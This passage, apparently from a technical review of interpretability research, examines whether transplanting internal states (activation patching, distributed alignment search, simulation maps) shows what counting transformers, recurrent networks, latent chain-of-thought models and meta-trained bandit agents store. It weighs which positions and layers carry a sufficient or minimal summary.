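Here *v*ᵢ is the value that token *i* contributes and *s*ᵢ is its weight. Suppose each D contributes +1, each R contributes −1, the start and trigger tokens contribute 0, and all weights are equal. After three demonstration tokens and one response, the sequence has six tokens and the output is (3 − 1)/6, or one third. After the third response, it has eight tokens and the output is (3 − 3)/8, or zero. The network only has to stop when the output reaches zero in the response phase, and the changing denominator doesn't affect when that happens.

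No position has to pass a running total to the next one under this scheme. Grant and colleagues report that all their transformers without positional encodings fit it. They also tested it directly in a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified Single-Object task. Adding the contributions of extra tokens to the sums inside attention changed where the network ended the sequence, as predicted, with 100% accuracy. This is better evidence for recomputation than the failed swap, because a specific predicted change in behaviour occurred.

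### The theorem on transformers without enough layers

The paper also has a theorem about how many layers a transformer needs to carry a cumulative state. Number the positions from 0 and write *s*ᵢ for the state after token *x*ᵢ. The state follows an update rule,

*s*ᵢ = *g*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ),

so each state depends on the previous state and the current token. Attention is causal, meaning that a position can read only itself and earlier positions. In each layer it reads those vectors as the previous layer left them.

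The proof counts how far the state can get with each layer:

1. Before any attention, position 0 holds *s*₀. Every other position holds only its own token.
2. Suppose that after *l* layers, positions 0 to *l* hold their states and later positions don't.
3. In the next layer, position *l* + 1 can read *s*ₗ from its neighbour and combine it with its own token, which gives *s*ₗ₊₁.
4. Position *l* + 2 reads its neighbour's vector as it was before this layer, when the neighbour had no state yet. It has to wait for another layer.
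5. The state therefore advances one position per layer, and position *t* needs at least *t* layers.

With a quantity of 20, the last response is at position 41, so a count built this way would need 41 layers. Even with a quantity of one, the last response is at position 3, so a two-layer transformer could not build the count this way.

The theorem assumes that position *i* holds its state if and only if the network has at least *i* layers, which already implies the conclusion. The fourth step also holds only if a position must get its state from its neighbour's state. But attention can read every earlier token at once, and in the averaging scheme above, one layer gives any position the difference between the two quantities. The theorem rules out accumulating a count step by step in a shallow transformer, but it doesn't rule out the transformer having the count.

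Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) sharpened this distinction in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* by proving that a transformer with far fewer layers than steps can exactly reproduce any finite-state automaton. This result covers counting to 20, which needs only a finite number of states. They also found that standard training led transformers to such shortcuts on a wide variety of automata.

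The swap experiment could therefore have turned out differently. A two-layer transformer could use its first layer to compute the token count at some position and its second to let later positions read that count. If the networks had worked this way and kept the count at the response tokens, the swap could have changed their behaviour.

A transformer with enough depth can pass the same kind of test. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, studied looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly. Each input lists the rules of a small machine with four, six or eight states, followed by up to 32 actions, and the network must give the machine's state and output. With 32 loops for 32 actions, the answer at position *k* first became correct at loop *k*, so the correct answers advanced one position per loop, as the theorem describes.

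Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that shared the machine and the last 24 actions but reached different states after the first eight. They copied the whole vector at position 8, after loop 8, from one run to the other. Of 256 pairs, 237 were discordant. They read each position's prediction at the loop where its answer first appears. In each of ten models, the predictions for all 237 discordant pairs followed the donor run at every position from 9 to 32. Copying a vector back into its own run changed no prediction.

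The recipient's first eight actions stayed visible to attention throughout, so the networks in this experiment could have recomputed the old state from them, as the shallow counting transformers apparently did. Because they used the transplanted vector instead, passing the test is evidence about what they learned.

Timing still matters in these networks. In a variant trained to keep its answers readable for longer, Zhou and colleagues froze each position's vector at the loop where its answer first appeared. Accuracy at the last position fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing the vectors two loops later restored it to 99.8%. A vector can hold a readable answer before later positions can use it, so a swap at the wrong layer may fail even at the position that carries the state.

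### Exchanging only the count

For recurrent networks, Grant and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a method from Geiger and colleagues that moves one variable and leaves the rest of the state in place. The method starts from a guess at the program the network follows. Grant and colleagues' "Up-Down" program keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response, and a phase variable that records whether the trigger has arrived. The program stops when the count reaches zero in the response phase. An alternative program, "Up-Up", counts demonstration tokens and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

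A network does not have to store each variable in its own neuron. For example, in a state with two neurons, the first could hold the count plus the phase and the second the count minus the phase, where the phase is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it.

| State | Count | Phase | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Recipient with only the first neuron copied | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
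| Recipient with only the count exchanged | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Copying one neuron gives a count that belongs to neither sequence and a phase that doesn't exist. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures the count and the other the phase. We can then exchange only the count coordinate and rotate back, which gives the last row. The recipient stays in its response phase and should produce five more responses before stopping.

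In general, write *d* for the donor's state, *r* for the recipient's, *Q* for the rotation, and *M* for a mask that is 1 on the coordinates to exchange and 0 elsewhere. The new state is

*Q*⁻¹[(1 − *M*)*Qr* + *MQd*].

Nobody knows the right rotation for a state of 128 numbers, so the researchers froze the network and trained the rotation on 10,000 pairs to make the network's output after the exchange match the program's. They then measured accuracy on 1,000 new pairs, counting a trial as correct only if every predictable token was right.

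Unlike a whole-state swap, this test leaves part of the recipient's state in place, so it can fail. It also provides evidence about how the network organises its memory, since it succeeds only if the experimenter can change the count without changing the phase. In the Multi-Object task, the GRUs and LSTMs matched the Up-Down program better than the Up-Up program, which suggests that they keep one count that goes up and then down. Alignment appeared at about the same point in training as task accuracy, and wider networks tended to align better.

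The rotation also matters in practice, beyond the toy example. In an LSTM with 20-dimensional state vectors, two neurons visibly tracked the count. Transplanting both neurons' values directly produced behaviour that matched the Up-Down program in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

### Approximate and failed alignments

Even with the good alignments, transplants became less accurate as the counts grew and as the gap between the donor's count and the recipient's widened. If the count were stored as a symbolic variable, accuracy would not depend on its value. One possible cause is that small numbers appear far more often in training, both for the network and for the rotation, because counting to 15 passes through every smaller number. The score therefore depends on the choice of pairs, and using only small, similar counts would inflate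 it.

The method did worse on the Same-Object task, where none of the programs matched the GRUs well with a rotation. A plot of one GRU's states suggested why. In the Multi-Object task, the state moves along a line during the demonstration and returns along a parallel line during the response. In the Same-Object GRU, the state jumps back to the start at the trigger and moves in the same direction again, in steps whose size depends on the quantity. The researchers wrote a third program, "Increment-Up", to imitate this pattern, but it reached only 58.1% with a rotation.

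They then replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map. A rotation can separate two variables only if the network stores them in perpendicular directions, and the linear map does not have that requirement. Accuracy on the Same-Object GRUs rose above 95% for the Up-Down program's count and phase, and for the Up-Up program's two counts.

We can't tell from this evidence whether the same networks follow the Up-Down or the Up-Up program. After five demonstration tokens and two responses, Up-Down stores 3 and Up-Up stores 5 and 2, but a linear map can convert between them because 3 is 5 minus 2. Grant and colleagues accept that high accuracy with a linear map is weaker evidence of which program a network follows. The map can't fit everything, though. On Increment-Up, it reached 72.2% accuracy for Multi-Object GRUs and 89.4% for Same-Object GRUs.

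Even when limited to rotations, the search selects any exchange that produces the desired output. That exchange may work by activating a pathway the network never normally uses, as in the three-unit example of Grant, Han and colleagues. Testing on new pairs guards against a rotation that works only on its training pairs, but not against this problem.

### Other places a transformer could keep the count

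The failed swap in the counting transformers supports only the conclusion that the count is not stored solely in the vector at a single response token. The network could still have a count, because the swap left the vectors at all other positions unchanged, and later positions could read any of them. Similarly, moving one of Agent 3's three registers did not show that the agent had no memory.

Attention patterns give this concern some empirical support. In the transformers with rotary encodings, Grant and colleagues found that positions in the response phase attended surprisingly little to response tokens. Replacing a vector that later positions barely attend to would change little, wherever the count was stored. The trigger token is a more plausible location, since it comes after the whole demonstration and could hold the total. The whole-vector swaps covered only response tokens, so they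 did not test this possibility.

The evidence on what these transformers do instead is mixed. One experiment used alignment search to exchange the +1 or −1 that each token should contribute if the network recomputes the total. Changing a demonstration token's +1 to a response token's −1 lowers the total by two, so the network should produce two fewer responses. The exchanges had the predicted effect in 80.0% of trials on the Multi-Object task and 93.5% on its Variable-Length version. The difference is consistent with networks that partly use token positions to determine when to stop, where the task makes this possible.

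Testing whether the count is spread over several positions requires moving several vectors together. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, did this with much larger, open-weight language models that had to count identical items. They replaced the vectors of the last eight to twelve items with those from a donor sequence, in most cases from layer 8 upward, and let the model continue through further items. The final answer continued exactly from the donor's count in 10 of 13 cases with gpt-oss-20b, 7 of 18 with the larger gpt-oss-120b, and 9 of 20 with gemma-4-26b. Sham transplants and swaps between sequences with the same count changed nothing.

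That is a partial transfer, in about half of the 51 cases, but swapping a single vector might easily have missed it. Dai and Fan also found that a single position can be misleading. In all six models they examined, a linear probe could read the running count from the final token's vector, yet editing the count along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at every item position from the middle layers onward changed the answer in three of the six models.

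Replacing the final token's whole vector at the last layer transferred the first token of the donor's answer. This is weak evidence about counting, because by that layer the model has already chosen a number to print. The part of the vector responsible for the transfer had the same function when the model was only copying a number from its prompt.

A successful transplant is also harder to interpret when the vector holds more than the count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines language models that count by writing a record for each item. Transplanting internal states from an earlier point made a Qwen model repeat the record it had just finished in 29 of 30 cases, and a Gemma model in 22 of 30. Sham transplants caused no repeats. But the transplanted states held both the content of the record and the progress so far, and either could have determined where the model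 resumed.

The hidden states of a small transformer trained on balanced brackets have the same ambiguity. Continuing such a string correctly requires knowing only how many brackets are still open. After seven brackets, this count has four possible values, but there are 35 possible strings. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the count left 58 to 84% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained, whereas the full string left about 3%. A successful transplant of this state could therefore be moving a record of the whole string, not only the count. Swapping states between different strings with the same count would help to show whether the network uses the extra detail.

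## Latent reasoning models: swapping intermediate states position by position

A latent chain-of-thought model replaces most of its written reasoning, which would leave a visible record of intermediate results, with a short series of internal vectors. In the usual procedure, described in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), the model feeds its final hidden state at one position back in as the input to the next position, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Training does not specify what each vector should contain.

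Each vector comes from the one before it, as in a recurrent network, but the model is still a transformer, so the position that produces the answer can attend to every earlier vector and to the prompt. Swapping the vector at one position leaves the other vectors in place, so the effect can depend heavily on which position the experimenter chooses.

### Swapping the middle of a two-step calculation

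Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, measured this position by position. They used CODI, which trains one network both to write out a calculation and to answer after a few latent steps. Their network was a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. It took six latent steps, with a marker before the first and another after the last.

The input is three numbers from 1 to 49, and the network calculates modulo 50, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

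*s*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂ + 1, *s*₃ = *s*₂*x*₃ + 1.

The answer is *s*₃, and *s*₂ is the intermediate value. If prompt A is 3, 4, 7, then *s*₂ is 13 and the answer is 92 modulo 50, or 42. If prompt B is 5, 6, 7, then *s*₂ is 31 and the answer is 218 modulo 50, or 18. Both prompts end in 7, so if a vector carries *s*₂ and the network relies on it, moving that vector from B into A should change A's answer from 42 to 18.

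Liang and Pan made this replacement one position at a time on many such pairs. They report percentages but not the number of pairs. The table gives the share of swaps that changed A's answer at all and the share that changed it to B's answer. The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below.

| Position | Any change from A's answer | Change to B's answer | Accuracy if the answer position can read only this one |
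|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| Latent step 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | – | 0% | 4% |

With 50 possible answers, a network that the swap had merely scrambled would give B's answer about 2% of the time. The high rates at the first three positions therefore show that the swap transferred something specific. Some swaps instead produced an answer belonging to neither prompt, so counting every changed answer as a success would overstate how often the transfer worked. This happened in 8.6% of swaps at the start marker, 17.4% at step 1 and 19.5% at step 2.

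### Why late swaps have no effect

The intermediate value is still present at the fifth step, so its disappearance can't explain the decay. Liang and Pan applied the network's output decoder to its internal vectors and could read *s*₂ at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly. Someone relying only on the probe would conclude that step 5 is about as important as step 1.

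The answer position is unlikely to recompute *s*₂ directly from the prompt, the way the shallow counting transformers apparently recomputed their totals. When Liang and Pan blocked it from attending to the two markers and all six latent steps, it could still read the three input numbers, but accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8% on problems the network had previously solved.

They then unblocked one position at a time (last column of the table). With any one of the first four latent steps unblocked, accuracy was at least 80%. The network evidently keeps several usable copies of the intermediate value, like the agent with three registers. A swap at step 5 replaces only one copy, so the answer position can still read A's value from steps 1 to 4.

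The start marker shows the reverse pattern. The answer position can make almost no direct use of the marker, yet swapping it has the largest effect. This makes sense because all six latent steps come after the marker and can take the new value from it. A swap at step 2 comes too late to change step 1, so the answer position may read two conflicting values. This could explain the growing share of answers that match neither prompt, though Liang and Pan did not test it.

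The same trained network therefore nearly passes at the start marker and fails at step 5. That failure is only weak evidence about the latent steps as a group, which could be tested by swapping steps 1 to 6 together. Swapping steps 3 to 6 would show whether the later copies can outweigh the earlier ones.

It is also unclear from the early swaps alone whether they moved the product *s*₂ or the separate values of *x*₁ and *x*₂. Prompts with different values of *s*₂ must also differ in *x*₁ or *x*₂, and a vector holding those two numbers separately could produce the same change if the network multiplied them later. The probe results suggest that the swaps moved the product, since probes can already decode *s*₂ at the start marker after the second layer.

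### One variable or the whole state

Because the pairs share their final number, they can test whether a position carries *s*₂, but not whether it carries everything the answer depends on. Pairing mazes that differ only in the cue has the same limit, and here there is direct evidence that the limit matters.

Liang and Pan ran the network on a correct prompt and on a version with *x*₃ doubled modulo 50, then copied vectors from the correct run into the altered one. Copying at any latent step recovered 0% of the lost accuracy, whereas copying at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. Several attention heads also attend directly from the answer position to *x*₃. The final number apparently bypasses the latent steps and is combined with *s*₂ only at the answer position.

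Suppose prompt B were 5, 6, 9 instead, with the answer 30. A perfect transfer of *s*₂ into prompt A would give 31 × 7 + 1, which is 18 modulo 50. That matches neither A's 42 nor B's 30, so a network that had scored 90.1% on the original pairs would have a donor-following rate close to zero.

The latent steps fail this test because the network has already received *x*₃ when they begin, so a sufficient state would have to carry it. The maze agent passed because its signal arrived after the transplant, as part of the continuation. Here the latent steps carry only one of the two variables that the answer depends on, and the network reads the other, *x*₃, from the prompt, which acts as a side channel. This is a sensible arrangement for a transformer, which loses nothing by leaving *x*₃ there.

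Even for *s*₂, some pairs test the memory less strictly than others. If *x*₃ is 10, intermediate values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so only the remainder of *s*₂ after division by 5 matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so give the same result for different values of *s*₂. On pairs with such an input, a swap can change the answer to B's without transferring all the information in *s*₂.

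This merging also limits how far the result extends. On problems with four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate values. When they used a prime modulus, where multiplication by a nonzero number never merges values, they could not decode even the last one on long problems. Accuracy on sequences of up to 32 numbers was 44% with modulus 50 and 9% with modulus 41. The swaps succeeded on short problems, and on harder ones the network can lack a clear intermediate state to swap.

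In other latent reasoning models, the latent vectors sometimes appear to matter very little. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that models trained with CODI and the related method Coconut often did not need their latent steps, particularly on logical reasoning problems. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) corrupted a model's input and then restored internal vectors one position at a time. On a task of following links through a graph, restoring prompt positions recovered much of the performance, but restoring latent steps recovered none. *Scratchpad Thinking* reports that a CODI model stores numbers at even-numbered steps and operates on them at odd-numbered steps, so an experiment that tests only one position could conclude either that the latent vectors matter or that they don't.

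### Natural swaps when the state is hard to see

A position can also give weak results because the task offers little to transfer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, studied this with small transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The process had four states and six symbols. (The study first appeared in May 2026, and a later revision replaced its design and main results.)

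X kept the probabilities of moving between states fixed and changed how much the symbols revealed about the state. One state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy version and 24% of the time in the hard version, where the other symbols are almost as common. For each of the three versions, five two-layer transformers came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction, so poor learning can't explain the differences between versions.

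To find candidate states, X sorted the vectors from one layer into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. It then performed natural swaps, replacing a vector with one from another real sequence, drawn from either the same cluster or a different one. It used up to 48 pairs for each trained network. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the swap, which is zero when they are identical. If the clusters work as states, swaps within a cluster should change the predictions little, while swaps between clusters should change them a lot.

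A second test, called state forcing, inserted the average vector of a chosen cluster. Its score is the distance between the model's prediction and the correct prediction for a process known to be in the chosen state, so lower is better.

| Version | Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters | Forcing with the right cluster | Forcing with a wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0087 | 0.2356 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
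| Medium | 0.0073 | 0.0795 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

The gap between the two kinds of swap falls from 0.227 to 0.072 and then to 0.002. Part of this fall is unavoidable. Even a network that stored the hidden state perfectly would show a much smaller gap in the hard version, because the hidden states predict more similar symbols there. For the first two states, the KL divergence between their symbol probabilities is about 2.5 nats in the easy version and 0.07 in the hard one.

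State forcing gives stronger evidence that specificity is lost. In the hard version, inserting the wrong cluster's average brings the prediction about as close to the target as inserting the right one's. Both improve on the unaltered network, which scores 0.0393, so inserting a vector has an effect that does not depend on which state it represents.

Four clusters also leave out information the network needs. Even an ideal observer who sees every previous symbol can identify the current hidden state only 56% of the time in the easy version and 38% in the hard one. The sufficient summary is the belief state, which a cluster label reduces to one of four values, so two sequences can share a label and still require different predictions.

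X measures each swap's effect only on the prediction at the same position. If X numbers the layers from zero, as is common, the swap comes after the network's last layer, too late to influence later positions. The swap would then show how well the clusters group similar predictions, but not whether the network carries a state forward.

X examined change over time separately by estimating how often the network moved from one cluster to another and comparing these estimates with the true probabilities. The error in the easy version was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, so most of the apparent success there came without learning. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where the error fell from 0.271 to 0.221.

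### Counting with and without a written list

The language models in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026), Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, had a longer continuation in which a swap could affect the output. They counted records, such as a city's audit score, scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. They worked in two modes, either answering immediately or first writing out the records they found.

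For the written lists, the experimenters used examples without item numbers, so that the count did not appear in the text. They copied the internal vectors for one item into the item before it. If the vectors of item six replace those of item five, a model that relies on them should continue with record seven and skip record six. They ran 30 trials per model, using ten passages with three starting points each. Qwen skipped ahead as predicted in 24 trials and Gemma in 21. In sham transplants, Qwen did so in none and Gemma in two.

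The effect lasted beyond the next item. After a successful skip, without another swap, the following record was also the one the donor state implied in 24 of 24 cases for Qwen and 20 of 21 for Gemma. Moving all of an item's tokens worked better than moving only its last token or last four tokens, so the choice of position mattered here too.

After swaps in the other direction, which usually made the models repeat a record, the models continued correctly less often. Qwen went on to the correct next record in only 5 of 29 cases, compared with 18 of 22 for Gemma. Judged by the first item alone, Qwen's transfer would have looked nearly perfect. The paper suggests, without testing it, that repeating a record prompts Qwen to recheck or restart its list. Consistent with this, Qwen continued correctly in 22 of 29 cases when the experimenters switched off its reasoning mode and told it to write only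 a bulleted list.

The transplanted states mix record content with progress, and the paper's smallest models give another reason for caution. In a four-layer transformer trained to list matching characters, transplants produced the donor's next character in 45% of cases, compared with 6.7% for sham transplants. Random changes of the same size produced it in 29%, so much of the improvement over the sham could come simply from disturbing the state.

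When the models answered without a list, the experimenters tested the records and the answer separately. They replaced the records with ordinary text, then restored the original vectors at those positions. Restoring them after the first layer reduced the counting error by roughly half of the true count. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma. This decay across layers resembles the decay across CODI's latent steps. Once the relevant information has moved from the records to later positions, restoring the records has little effect.

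The pattern reverses at the answer position, where swaps work best at the end of the network. Moving the whole vector after the final layer produced the donor's count in 23 of 24 pairs for Qwen and 26 of 26 for Gemma. With a written list, it did so in 39 of 40 pairs for Qwen and 36 of 40 for Gemma. But, as with Dai and Fan's swaps at the last layer, success this late is weak evidence of how the models counted.

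In the four-layer transformer trained to answer without a list, for example, swapping the vector after the final layer reproduced the donor run's prediction in all 180 pairs, but that prediction matched the donor's true count in only 17.2% of them. The vector therefore contained everything needed to determine the model's output, whether or not that output was correct.

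## Meta-trained agents: running one machine from another machine's state

A recurrent network that stored its whole history would pass a whole-state transplant as easily as one that stored a perfect summary. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know what the perfect summary is. In bandit tasks and simple prediction tasks, we can derive this summary from probability theory and compare a trained network with an agent that stores only that summary.

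### Counting successes and failures

A *bandit* is a set of slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. In the simplest version, each pull pays 1 or 0, and each arm's chance of paying is drawn at random at the start of an episode and then stays fixed. The agent has to divide its pulls between learning about the arms and using the one that looks best.

Suppose there are two arms, and two agents have each made four pulls:

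- History A: arm 1 pays, arm 1 fails, arm 2 pays, arm 1 pays.
- History B: arm 2 pays, arm 1 pays, arm 1 pays, arm 1 fails.

If arm 1 succeeds with probability *p* and arm 2 with probability *q*, the results in history A have probability *p* × (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*, and those in history B have probability *q* × *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). Both equal *p*²(1 − *p*)*q*. Bayes' rule uses the results only through this probability, so both histories lead to the same beliefs about *p* and *q*. Those beliefs depend only on the counts, which are two successes and one failure for arm 1, and one success and no failures for arm 2.

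If every payout rate is equally likely at the start, the estimated rate after *s* successes and *f* failures is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). That gives 3/5 for arm 1 and 2/3 for arm 2. Arm 2 has the higher and less certain estimate, so an optimal agent pulls it next after either history.

The estimates alone would predict the next reward, but they would not be a sufficient Markov state because the agent can't update them without the counts. An arm with one success and one failure has an estimate of 1/2, and so does an arm with ten of each. Another success raises the first estimate to 3/5 but the second only to 12/23, or about 0.52.

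The counts are also much more compact than the history. After 20 total pulls across two arms, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

### Translating a state from one machine to another

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used these known summaries to examine what recurrent networks store. They *meta-trained* LSTMs, training them on a new task in each episode, such as a bandit with new payout rates. The weights are fixed after training, so the network can adapt to a new task only through its state.

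They compared each network with a Bayes-optimal agent by treating both as state machines. Each machine combines an input with its current state to produce an output and a new state. Take two machines N and M, and let *n* be a state of N, *x* the next input, and *φ* a function that translates states of N into states of M. If *g* gives a machine's next state and *f* its output, then M *simulates* N when

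*g*_M(*φ*(*n*), *x*) = *φ*(*g*_N(*n*, *x*)) and *f*_M(*φ*(*n*), *x*) = *f*_N(*n*, *x*)

for every state and input that can occur. The first equation means that translating a state and then running M leads to the same place as running N and then translating. The second means that the outputs agree. This is a transplant in which the donor and recipient are different machines, and *φ* converts between their formats. Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea from theoretical computer science, where two machines that simulate each other count as computationally equivalent.

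Real networks satisfy these equations only approximately, so the researchers trained *φ* as a small neural network and measured two errors. Both machines receive the same inputs throughout.

- **State dissimilarity**, *D*ₛ, is the mean squared distance between the translated state and the state that M reached by itself.
- **Output dissimilarity**, *D*ₒ, compares N's outputs with the outputs M gives from the translated states. In prediction tasks it is the KL divergence between the two predictions, summed over the episode. In bandits it is the difference in reward, because two optimal agents may choose different arms when the arms are equally good.

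The measurements cover less than the definition does, because the researchers translate the state again at every step and never run M for several steps from a single translated state. A small error that grows over later steps could therefore go unnoticed.

The experiments used 14 tasks with episodes of 20 steps. In ten, the network predicted the next observation from a random source with an unknown parameter, such as a biased coin or a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with yes-or-no rewards and two with normally distributed rewards. The LSTM's states had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, while the optimal agent's states needed two to four.

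The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. When the network's state was translated into the optimal agent's, the optimal agent could take over, with state and output dissimilarity both close to negligible. In the opposite direction, state dissimilarity was usually low but output dissimilarity was not negligible, so the network could not always take over accurately from the optimal agent.

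### What the asymmetry means

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks use different states for histories that the optimal agent treats as the same. For example, the coin-toss sequences heads, tails, heads and tails, heads, heads contain the same number of heads and tails, but the network may end up in a different state after each.

To see why this affects only one direction, suppose a network stores all four bandit counts plus a fifth number, which is 1 if the first pull was of arm 2 and 0 otherwise. Translating its state into counts only requires dropping the fifth number. Translating counts back into its state requires filling that number in, but histories A and B have identical counts and different fifth numbers. If the two histories are equally common, the value with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for both and never produced by the network itself.

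Networks that store different things would give different patterns:

| What the network's state holds | Network to optimal | Optimal to network |
|---|---|---|
| All four counts | works | works |
| All four counts and which arm came first | works | fails |
| Arm 1's counts only | fails | works |
| Arm 1's counts and which arm came first | fails | fails |

Translating from the network to the optimal agent therefore tests whether the network's state is sufficient, and translating back tests whether it is minimal, meaning that it holds nothing extra. This matches the standard statistical definition given in *AI in a vat* (2025), where a sufficient summary is minimal if one can calculate it from every other sufficient summary.

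*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) compares summaries of different sizes for a small random process whose smallest sufficient summary has four states. An eight-state summary shared more information with the history than the four-state one (1.74 against 1.34), but adding the previous summary barely improved prediction in either case, so the extra information was not needed for prediction. With only two states, the shared information fell to 0.68 and adding the previous summary improved prediction by 0.11, which shows that the two-state summary had lost information it needed.

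Trained networks often resemble the eight-state case. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found the sufficient statistic embedded in a strictly larger space across 60 LSTMs and GRUs that predicted random walks on a grid. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) found that networks that combine noisy cues or track a moving quantity recode their inputs instead of compressing them into the minimal summary.

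They also explain why a successful transfer can hide this. Earlier researchers had trained a network to combine two cues, frozen it, and connected it to a larger network with a third cue. The larger network performed optimally, which looked like evidence that the frozen network passed on a proper probability estimate. But the larger network could have performed just as well with a "copycat" that only passed along the two original cues.

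The implant procedure could also account for part of the asymmetry in the 2020 experiments. Before fitting the map, Mikulik and colleagues reduced the LSTM's state to its main directions of variation, keeping as many directions as there are numbers in the optimal agent's state. To implant an optimal state, they used the map to set those directions and set the rest, which held 3 to 12% of the trained state's variation, to their averages. State dissimilarity doesn't measure the effect of this averaging because it compares only the mapped directions, but the network's output can depend on the others. The implanted state may also be one that the network never reaches by itself.

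### Training the state to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a different training objective brings the network's state closer to the optimal one. It compares two agents. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 values, and the policy reads only the bottleneck. One agent, RL², learns everything from reward. The other uses reward only to train its policy. Its recurrent layer and bottleneck learn to predict the next observation and reward, with a penalty on large changes in the bottleneck's estimate.

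The tasks go well beyond fixed bandits, though each still has an optimal belief that the researchers could calculate:

- In the dynamic bandit, each arm switches at random between a higher and a lower payout rate.
- In the Tiger task, the agent chooses between a door hiding a treasure worth 10 and a door hiding a tiger that costs 100. It can pay 1 to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is right only 70 or 80% of the time. In the dynamic version, the tiger also changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step.
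- In the oracle bandit, one of ten ordinary arms pays 5 and the others pay 1. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm.
- In the latent goal cart task, the agent moves a cart towards a hidden goal at one end of a track, using noisy rewards to work out which end.

The table gives the state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100, for translation from the optimal agent to the network, the direction that tests minimality. The Tiger rows use 80% listening accuracy.

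| Task | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, bottleneck | RL², recurrent layer | Predictive agent, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 2.38 | 1.09 | 10.26 | 4.86 |
| Tiger | 8.04 | 2.92 | 24.95 | 28.31 |
| Dynamic Tiger | 6.27 | 1.78 | 29.50 | 14.39 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | 53.72 | 39.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 30.51 | 13.16 | 36.02 | 32.78 |

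In every row, the predictive agent's bottleneck has the lowest error. Its recurrent layer is not consistently closer to minimal than RL²'s, and in the two-armed bandit it is further away. Translating from either agent's recurrent layer to the optimal agent gave errors of at most 1.19 in these tasks, so the recurrent layers still show the asymmetry that Mikulik and colleagues found.

Meta-training therefore does not necessarily lead to the 2020 result. A recurrent network can pass its policy a nearly minimal summary, at least if training rewards prediction and the experimenter examines the right layer. A narrow layer alone is not enough, since both agents had bottlenecks of the same size.

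Comparing the columns requires some caution because mean squared error depends on the scale of the target. A layer with small values will have small errors even if the translation is poor. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states before comparing them, but Kuo and colleagues don't describe doing so. Output dissimilarity avoids this problem because it is in units of reward, and by that measure the agents are often much closer. In the dynamic Tiger task with 80% accuracy, translating the optimal state into the bottleneck gave an output error of 2.01 for RL² and 1.99 for the predictive agent, so anything else in RL²'s bottleneck made little difference to the reward.

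A bottleneck can also hold less than the optimal agent's state without harming behaviour. In the two-armed bandit, translating to the optimal agent's state gave an error of 5.41 from RL²'s bottleneck and 1.19 from its recurrent layer, yet RL² came close to the optimal return. The policy uses each bottleneck value for only one action, and the next value is computed from the recurrent layer. As with the waiting robot, the current action can require less information than later ones, and here only the recurrent layer has to keep the information for later actions. On the last pull, for example, the policy needs only which arm has the higher estimate.

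Losing information did more harm in the oracle bandit. The best strategy is to pull the oracle first and then the arm it identifies, which earns an average of 25.55 over six pulls. Trying ordinary arms until one gives a reward of 5 earns only 14.4. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use the result consistently. Translating its recurrent layer to the optimal belief gave an error of 0.51, compared with 6.45 for its bottleneck. Much of the information apparently reached the recurrent layer but not the bottleneck, which feeds the policy.

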